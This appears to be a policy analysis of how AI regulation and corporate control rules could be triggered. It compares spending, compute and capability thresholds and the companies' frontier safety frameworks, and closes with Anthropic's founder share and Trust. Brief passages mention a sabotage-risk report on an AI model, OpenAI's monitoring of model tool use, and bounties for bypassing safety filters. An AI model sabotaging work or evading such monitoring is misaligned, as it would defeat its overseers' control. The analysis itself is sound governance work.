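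The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or let spending on either compute or research meet the threshold. They could also use a hybrid trigger that covers the whole company once it has trained one model with 10²⁶ FLOP or $100 million of compute.

Because the sample statute counts what a company "plans to spend," it covers companies sooner than California's revenue test. Suppose a new company raises $3 billion in January and budgets $1.5 billion for AI research that year. The sample statute would cover it immediately, while California's revenue condition would not apply until the calendar year after the company's sales first passed $500 million.

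Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves. It might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a highly capable model without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it, and create a serious risk only by using them together. A rule based on examining one model at a time could miss all of these dangers.

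Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in their processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products, which do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory. They also expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, so lawmakers would need to update a spending threshold less often.

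A company-level trigger is also better suited to a rule that changes who controls a company, because training compute describes one model and a developer may train dozens. If crossing 10²⁶ FLOP once were enough to move board seats, a single training run could permanently change who runs the company. Annual spending reflects the scale of the whole business, but it can fall, so drafters would need to decide whether to reverse the change in control when it does.

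Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They add that an attempt would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

They have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. They think the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion would pay for about 14 final training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could therefore train one such model and meet the compute condition in California's SB 53 while staying far below the spending threshold.

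### Can training compute still identify powerful models?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering. It answers better when it reasons for longer, which takes more computation at run time. Its training compute is the same however long it reasons, so Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold based on training compute misses an important source of its ability. They raise the same concern about systems in which hundreds of small models work on a task in parallel.

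Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would need a very broad reading to cover this source of capability. Caputo was writing amid reports, disputed by some experts, that companies were getting less from larger pre-training runs. The problem remains even if those reports are wrong, because two systems with the same training compute can still differ greatly in what they do at run time.

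Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds and suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, or even run-time compute. Lawmakers could also cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, though the article concedes this is a fudge. Reinforcement learning is fairly simple to add because it is part of training, but run-time compute is much harder because it depends on how people use the model after its release.

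Capable small models may also fall below compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft research that put it at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure may be wrong. If a model of that size were trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Caputo reports for leading models of the time, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the US threshold of 10²⁶, which the model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach.

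Defenders of compute thresholds accept that these thresholds will miss some dangerous models. Transformer argues that the alternative is worse, because regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups could not afford. It also expects new dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models with the most compute. If tests of one generation find nothing dangerous, regulators could raise the threshold before the next. The EU can also designate individual models, so it could still catch a small but capable one if officials notice it in time.

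### What counts as training compute

The hypothetical model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP also shows why it matters what counts as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They reasoned in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that recalculating the total for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that all post-training, including reinforcement learning, used 10 to 20% of the training total, and many observers expected the share to grow.

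If post-training takes a fifth of the total, the model's full training compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold would cover the model because the EU counts post-training, but a rule that used Heim and Koessler's definition would not.

Neither definition captures how much post-training can improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The model might then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although its official count would have risen by only a quarter. They would address this by testing the improved model's capabilities, but a model that stays below the threshold might never be tested.

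*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that supports thresholds, says there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning, while the EU adds the developer's own fine-tuning to the original total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan asked how regulators should count several other kinds of work. Eleven days after they published, the Commission answered some of these questions in its guidelines.

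Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. The European Commission counts the computation used to make it, including for samples that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count the computation used to make synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

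Training runs often fail partway through, and developers restart them from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the repeated work should count twice. The Commission's general rule is to count whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving out work lost in the failure, but its guidelines do not address this case directly. They do exclude failed experiments with synthetic data when the developer discards the results.

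They also exclude the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when a developer uses its outputs to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. This makes the count simpler, but the smaller model may gain much of its ability from training that isn't counted.

The hardest case involves discoveries made by AI. Suppose a model above the threshold finds a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should count as covered because a covered model made it possible. If so, the same question arises about the next model the successor helps design, and about discoveries that people also contributed to.

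The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". This wording leaves open whether the exclusion applies when an AI system learns the lesson. A research-spending trigger avoids the question, because the company pays for the research whichever model makes the discovery. It would still miss a developer whose discoveries made research so cheap that its spending stayed below the threshold.

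Heim and Koessler argue that exact methods of counting compute matter little when compute grows so fast. The Commission allows providers a 30% margin of error, which equals only about ten weeks of growth if compute doubles every six months. A frontier developer will soon be clearly above the threshold under any definition. The counting method matters much more for a company that stays near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that US states could reach different conclusions about the same model.

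### Three variables and the records that prove them

Training compute measures the computation that went into one model. Total compute spend is what a company pays for all its computing, and research spend is what it pays to develop AI, including its researchers' salaries. The table shows how the same activities would count under each measure, using the Commission's definition of training compute.

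| Activity | Training compute | Total compute spend | Research spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a model | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning before release | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Counts | Counts |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Counts only for the parent | Counts | Counts |
| Answering customers' questions | Excluded | Counts, unless the rule exempts it | Excluded |
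| Researchers' salaries | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |

To verify a model's training compute, an inspector would need its parameter count, the number of tokens it processed, and logs of which chips ran and for how long. The Commission already expects providers to document their method and assumptions. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company's usage records provide an independent check. A developer that owns its data centres has no such independent records, but an inspector can use its electricity bills to check whether the reported figure is plausible.

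Total compute spend is documented in cloud invoices, chip purchases, data-centre leases and power bills, and the seller has a matching record of each. The rule would have to specify when a purchase counts. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips and expects them to last five years. The purchase would cross a $1 billion threshold immediately if the rule counted the full price at payment, but would never cross it if the rule spread the price evenly over the chips' life, at $600 million a year.

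This variable also includes the run-time computing that training compute misses, but it can rise whether a system becomes more capable or just more popular. A company that doubles its number of users may need twice as many chips to serve the same model. Excluding the computing used to serve customers would fix this, but it would require records of what each group of chips was doing.

Research spending appears in audited accounts and can be checked against payroll records, supplier contracts and computing bills. A conglomerate's accounts may show a single research total that also covers phones, cars or medicines, so an inspector would need project-level budgets to separate the AI work. To prove that a company "plans to spend" more than $1 billion, the inspector would look at approved budgets, board minutes and statements to investors.

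Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger therefore has its own definitional problems. An accountant can add up the cost of a project, but someone else has to judge whether its foreseeable aim was a model with broad, human-level reasoning. The judgment on any one project will rarely matter for a company that spends several billion dollars a year on AI, but it could determine whether a company at $900 million crosses the threshold. The sample statute also leaves unclear whether research on making models safer counts towards the total. If it does, a company close to the threshold could stay below it by cutting that research.

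## The case for capability evaluations

Revenue, compute and research spending measure a company's resources. The argument for capability triggers is that a rule should respond to what the company's models can do, because much of the danger comes from those capabilities. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company built it cheaply.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning. If a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. A model that has reached one may still be safe to release, depending on who can use it and how well the safeguards work.

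A capability finding also helps a company choose its safeguards. If a model can give dangerous information about pathogens, the company can filter its answers on that subject. If it is good at breaking into computers, the company can test it on an isolated network. A revenue figure such as $500 million doesn't help with that choice. A company also can't escape a capability threshold by moving a model into a subsidiary, because the model's capabilities stay the same.

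### How a frontier safety framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found accountability provisions in the policies of twelve companies, but conditions for halting development in only eight. The leading frameworks follow roughly the same steps:

1. The company chooses a harm and works out what a model would have to be able to do to cause it. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of capabilities that they require.
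2. It describes the level of capability that would call for stronger safeguards. This is the threshold.
3. It tests the model, giving it the tools and run-time computing power that a determined user might supply. The tests should show when a model is getting close to the threshold, so that the company has time to prepare.
4. Senior staff decide whether the model has reached the threshold, using the test results and expert opinion.
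5. The company applies safeguards. Security measures make it harder to steal the model, and deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, make it harder to misuse.

The companies name different decision-makers for the fourth step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind assigns decisions about acceptable risk to "the appropriate governance function", a phrase that doesn't identify a specific person or group.

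Anthropic's early policy measured the safety margin in the third step in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin, meaning that if a model passed, one with six times its effective compute should still have been below the threshold. It tested again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, which would leave a margin of 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) by the next test.

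In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its methods. It switched to informal estimates of how further training would affect a model's abilities. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, but it gives no general figure for the gap.

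### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May 2026 as still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes.

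Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so weapons make for the closest comparison between the three companies.

| Company | Who gets help | How much help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
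| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | The model gives "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

"Uplift" and "counterfactual assistance" both mean help beyond what people could get without the model. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. If they used the previous year's models as the baseline, each new model might add only a little, and their models could become very dangerous without ever crossing the threshold.

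Google DeepMind's wording also requires an estimate of harm. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it adds 100 expected deaths a year. A laboratory test can measure how much the model helps a novice, but the company also has to estimate how many novices would attempt an attack and how many people they might kill.

### What follows automatically

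Crossing a threshold creates an obligation, but managers usually decide what would satisfy it.

| Company | What the framework requires | What management decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A published analysis of the risks, and an outside review in some cases | Whether the model has crossed a threshold, and whether the benefits of releasing it justify the risks |
| OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Which safeguards to use, and when they are sufficient |
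| Google DeepMind | A closer assessment at an alert threshold, and a safety case before outside release at a critical level | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether to use the recommended level of security |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Google DeepMind's managers have a lot of discretion under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. They can accept weaker security than the framework recommends if it matches what other companies use for similar models. If a model sets off an alert but they judge that it is still far from the critical level, they can move the alert threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the update, welcomes some of the changes but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

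The clearest automatic consequence in Anthropic's policy is outside review. If a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information, Anthropic must give a fuller version to at least one outside reviewer and ask the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. Anthropic still decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, but after that it can't skip the review without breaking its own policy.

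### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, with stricter ones for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and now makes fewer promises about what it would do alone.)

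In October 2024, Anthropic changed how its policy would activate the next level of safeguards. Until then it had relied on tests specified in advance. Under the new version, it had to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold, or else apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic also described the ASL-3 safeguards it was planning, including filters that would scan users' requests and the model's answers as they appeared, and tighter control over access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

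On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had activated them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force was eight days old. The relevant threshold, which was close to today's, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, though it had not determined that it was. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. A better written plan is still far from a working weapon, but the result made it hard to argue that the model was of little help.

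The activation changed several things for users and staff:

- Filters blocked a narrow set of requests and answers about these weapons. Vetted users with legitimate needs could get exemptions.
- Anthropic offered rewards to people who found ways round the filters, and monitored for new ones.
- It brought in more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, more than one person had to approve access to them, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

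Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released the same day, stayed under the older ASL-2 safeguards. A trigger based on company size would have treated the two models alike, because the same company made both.

The safeguards stayed in place after the doubt about Opus 4 ended, and Anthropic's 2026 policy still promises to maintain or improve on them. But activating them did not change anyone's authority, so the executives who made the finding kept the same power over the next model.

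### How "cannot rule out" changes the burden of proof

If a rule applies only once someone proves that a model is dangerous, a developer can release a model while its risks are still uncertain. A developer that runs few tests will find little proof and face few restrictions. If the rule applies unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, safeguards are required until the uncertainty is resolved, so the developer has a reason to test properly.

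A simple cost comparison shows when the second approach makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, L the expected loss from releasing such a model without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million, and releasing a model over the threshold without them would cause a $2 billion loss. The company should activate them if the probability that the model is over the threshold is above 1%. If it waited until the model was more likely than not to be over, it could release a model with a 49% chance of being over without safeguards, accepting an expected loss of $980 million to save $20 million.

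If wrongly replacing a good board would destroy $1 billion of value, then under the same formula a transfer of control should wait until the probability is above 50%. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a sensible standard for adding filters and security, which a company can later remove, but a poor one for permanently changing who runs the company.

OpenAI used the same standard for Astra, a model it was still developing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

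The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the run-time computing it monitored.

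The new monitoring system reverses the burden of proof on a smaller scale. When it raises a highest-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI had gained a 25-day head start by acting on the earlier, uncertain finding.

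OpenAI improvised much of its response. When the company published its framework, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it had not yet worked out what it would do at the Critical level. Sixteen months later, after that threshold had become relevant, OpenAI was still designing some of the measures for it.

The standard also gets harder to apply as models improve, because companies can rule out less and less. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had the burden of proof, but it also decided whether it had met that burden. The accuracy of the tests is a further problem.

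### Can a capability finding move control?

The existing rules closest to a capability trigger are those that give rights to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to loops, the company's charter requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of the company's shares changes hands.

The notice matters because the Trust's power over Anthropic's directors is of little use once a powerful model has been transferred to another company. With advance notice, the Trust can ask its own directors to oppose the deal. The charter gives it no extra votes in this case, so the outcome depends on how many directors it has on the board at the time and whether they agree with it.

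Anthropic's safety policy goes a little further. The Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, and has to approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report on their own. But if they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, so the decision needs the consent of people outside management.

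This policy transfers control over one decision if the executives use a certain kind of argument, so a capability finding alone won't trigger it. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust, so it is less secure than a right in the charter.

In Aghion and Bolton's theory, the state of the world should decide who has control. Whether a model can do the work of a whole research staff is a closer proxy for that state than whether the company has raised $6 billion. If the worry is that a few founders would control such a model, the rule could transfer power when the model appears.

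The main difficulty is that the people who make the finding would lose power as a result. The executives who classified Opus 4 had to accept filters and security controls. If the same finding had made them lose control of the board, they would have had a much stronger reason to decide that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI's former agreement with Microsoft created a similar conflict of interest by tying some of Microsoft's rights to a declaration that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence.

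A board majority can also last indefinitely, while the capability finding that triggers it is about one model, which the company may retire within a year or two. A veto over that model's release would fit the finding better, because it would give outsiders power over the decision the finding bears on and would end when the model is no longer in use.

### Writing capability into law

Most laws on frontier AI still identify models by their training compute. Illinois has joined California and New York in using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a draft federal bill would do the same. Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that this threshold has no strong technical basis. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that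 about 30 notable models will be over it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on the capabilities that could lead to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The center would consult companies and update the definition as the technology changed. This would keep the law focused on dangerous models, but would leave the center with the hardest part, choosing the tests and passing scores.

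Earlier rules also included capability definitions. Executive Order 14110 covered models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, among other dangers. But its reporting duties relied on compute until officials could set better technical conditions.

The EU's test for systemic risk is also based on capability, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. When deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, the Commission can consider the model's test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. But the comparison only ranks models against each other and doesn't measure whether any of them is dangerous. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 might be far behind the most advanced models in 2028 and still be able to do so.

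California's SB 53 leaves the large developers it covers to define their own capability thresholds in the frameworks that they must publish and follow. The law makes a previously voluntary practice enforceable, although the companies still choose the wording.

Critics can fairly object that capability thresholds are too vague for law. A company can count operations, but what counts as "significantly help" or "meaningful" is a matter of opinion. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, where "any team" could mean one team or every team. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds.

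Anthropic's experience with its own threshold for automated research supports the objection. The company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Readers of the February 2026 version could not tell whether the second test meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

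In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and that AI brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold growth make ninefold growth. But the overall trend would be unchanged, so the model would not have crossed the July threshold on this test. A court applying the February wording could not have known about this exception.

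The best reply is that vague legal standards often work if someone is responsible for applying them. US merger law forbids deals that may substantially lessen competition, which is no more precise than "significantly help". Companies can work with this standard because a dollar threshold determines which deals they must report, and officials review those deals before they close. An AI law could work the same way if it adopted Heim and Koessler's division of labour between compute thresholds and capability tests.

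This answers the objection reasonably well for oversight, where a company can ask the regulator what it has to do. A contingent transfer of control needs a definite date, because directors and shareholders have to know whose votes count. The drafter can supply one by making the trigger a named body's published finding that a model has reached the threshold, much as Anthropic's charter relied on the board's finding about funds raised.

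## The case for dates, named events and human judgement

Besides using a measure of growth or capability, drafters can have a rule take effect on a set date, when a named event happens, or when an authority reviews a company and decides the rule should apply to it.

### Calendar dates

A date needs no test, audit or certifier. A company can't postpone it by raising less money or training a smaller model, which is why Anthropic's charter used a date as a backstop to its $6 billion threshold.

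A date's weakness is that it doesn't adjust to how fast the company grows. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about 670 times its 2023 rate. Anyone in 2023 who set a date by estimating when the company would become powerful would have had to foresee that growth. A rule that starts too late misses the years when it matters most, while one that starts too early burdens a company that may still be small.

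### How long should founders keep their extra votes?

The fullest debate about dates concerns companies with more than one class of shares. Founders usually hold a class with extra votes, so they can sell most of the company and still control it. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

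*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that dual-class share structures should not last forever. A founder's vision may be worth protecting when a company goes public, but the founder's skills can become outdated as the business changes. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they lose less money when they make bad decisions.

Founders can't be relied on to give up their extra votes voluntarily. Suppose a founder owns 5% of a company worth $100 billion, and control brings the founder private benefits worth $1 billion. If ending the extra votes would raise the company's value by $10 billion, the founder would gain $500 million but lose $1 billion, and would refuse. A founder with a 20% stake would gain $2 billion and agree. Founders with the smallest stakes therefore have the strongest reason to keep their extra votes.

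Bebchuk and Kastiel propose ending the extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend them. A founder who is still doing well can win that vote. The requirement puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to keep control, much as a "cannot rule out" standard puts it on a developer.

Studies of these companies over time give the proposal some support. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with extra-vote shares were worth more than similar single-class companies when they went public, but this premium faded within about six to nine years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a comparison by the agency's staff showing that, seven or more years after going public, companies with permanent extra-vote shares traded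 at a significant discount to those whose extra votes had an end date.

Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg also reports, cover an earlier stage, the three years after a company goes public. Over that period, technology companies with several share classes returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable stocks, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. This fits the view that founder control helps at first, though investors may simply be more willing to accept extra votes for founders at the most promising companies.

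Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon oppose a uniform time limit in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019). They argue that the evidence is too mixed to justify any particular number of years, and that an average conceals large differences between companies. One company may still find its founder indispensable in year ten, while another's founder is a liability by year three. A known end date could also distort the founder's decisions as it approaches, for example by encouraging them to sell the company while they still control the vote. Fisch and Solomon see more promise in events such as the founder's departure or the sale of most of the founder's stake. Marc Moore similarly argued for sunsets based on the transfer of shares in a 2019 post on Columbia Law School's blog.

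Fisch and Solomon have the better argument about the number of years. Companies' choices vary widely. Groupon limited its founders' extra votes to five years, and Workday limited its founders' to twenty. But Fisch and Solomon's objection is weaker against a time limit that shareholders can extend, because shareholders can consider how the company is doing when they vote.

Even ten years is a very long time for an AI company. If the training compute of frontier systems kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a millionfold in that time. A two-year limit would allow only sixteenfold growth, but it would also apply to a company that had barely grown.

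### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic chose a named event to end its founders' extra votes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for a single Class F share that the company would issue immediately before completing its initial public offering (IPO). The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't choose.

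The IPO, which closed in November 2026, was therefore itself a trigger. It gave the founders more voting power just as the company reached a new size. A growth trigger that handed control to outsiders would have the opposite effect.

A company called Founder LLC owns the share. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can direct how the share votes, because a majority decides. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

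Issuing new stock can't dilute the 50.1%. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Giving away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do, would leave them with about 2% of the company and more than half of the general vote. Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about this kind of gap between ownership and voting power.

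The share ends if too few founders remain. A founder can leave the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report on an early copy of the filing. The limit on selling is loose. Lichtenberg found that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. At the offer price of $83, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million.

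Ya Libnan reports that the share begins to lapse, starting a transition period, when two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain. Lichtenberg, working from the public filing, gives the same number, describing the condition as fewer than three founders remaining in the LLC for 90 days. If departing founders could always name successors, the count might never fall to two.

Control also becomes more concentrated as founders leave. Directing the share takes four members when there are seven but only two when there are three, so two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote just before the sunset begins.

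When the share ends, its votes disappear instead of passing to the Trust. The holders of Class A shares are left with the whole general vote:

| | While the Class F share exists | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General shareholder votes | Founder LLC 50.1%, Class A 49.9% | Class A 100% |
| Three of the seven directors | Founder LLC has the majority of votes | Class A holders elect them |
| The other four directors | The Trust elects them | The Trust elects them |
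| Directors' terms | Board not divided into groups | Three groups with staggered three-year terms |

Amazon and Google would gain no votes from the change. They held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but their Class N shares have no general vote. Those shares usually become Class A only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

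KSL notes that companies once used staggered boards to deter hostile takeovers. With seven directors in three similar groups, a buyer who controlled the election of every seat would need two annual elections to win a majority. Staggering adds little protection while the Trust can elect four directors, because a buyer of all the Class A shares could fill only three seats. The filing also provides for the possibility that the Trust's own share ends, and staggering would matter much more then.

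### What the founders and the Trust can do to each other

While both special shares exist, the founders and the Trust can each block some of what the other wants. Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger or a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. If the Trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors agree, they can keep a merger the founders want from reaching a vote. The founders can use their 50.1% to defeat a merger those directors support.

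The Trust's directors could also dismiss the chief executive, since a board appoints the company's officers. But a dismissed founder might keep a say over the Class F share, because the grounds Ya Libnan lists for leaving the LLC include removal for cause but not dismissal without cause. To end the share by removing founders, someone would have to establish cause against five of the seven, so whoever decides whether there is cause has some power over the sunset.

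The founders have less direct influence over who the trustees are. According to Zinner, existing trustees appoint trustees by majority vote and must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. This requirement does not give the committee a veto. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely, so each needs the support of colleagues to stay. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders did help choose the first trustees.

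The founders' stronger power, which Mowshowitz identified, is that they can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That is fair in that the Trust would choose most of the board, but Popular AI notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

### What a count of founders measures

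A count of people in office is about as easy to verify as a trigger can be. Death and resignation are usually clear facts, and a US public company must report the departure of a director or certain top executives within four business days. The main uncertainty is whom to count, and a list of names settles that. Benjamin Mann, for example, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and Wise notes that, according to the filing, people often call Mann a co-founder. But Mann is not a member of Founder LLC, so Mann's departure would not affect the share.

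The count also fits Anthropic's stated reason for the share, which is that these seven people are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That reason would no longer apply if they left.

But the count doesn't depend on how powerful the company or its models have become. The share would stay in force if Anthropic trained a model that replaced its entire research staff while all seven founders remained, and it would end if five founders resigned in a year when the company's models barely improved.

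The fifth departure could take a long time to come. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of leaving each year and none were replaced, it would come after about 22 years on average, well beyond the longest limit Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest. With a 10% chance, it would take about 11 years. These figures are only illustrative, because founders may leave together after a quarrel. But all seven were still at the company more than five years after they started it.

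A founder-count sunset can therefore limit how long a particular group keeps its special votes, but it can't ensure that outsiders gain control before the company's technology becomes dangerous. That would require a named event more closely tied to the danger, such as a serious safety incident or the transfer of a highly capable model to another company. Those events are harder to define than a resignation, and an incident may trigger the rule too late to prevent the harm.

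### Designation after review: the MetLife case

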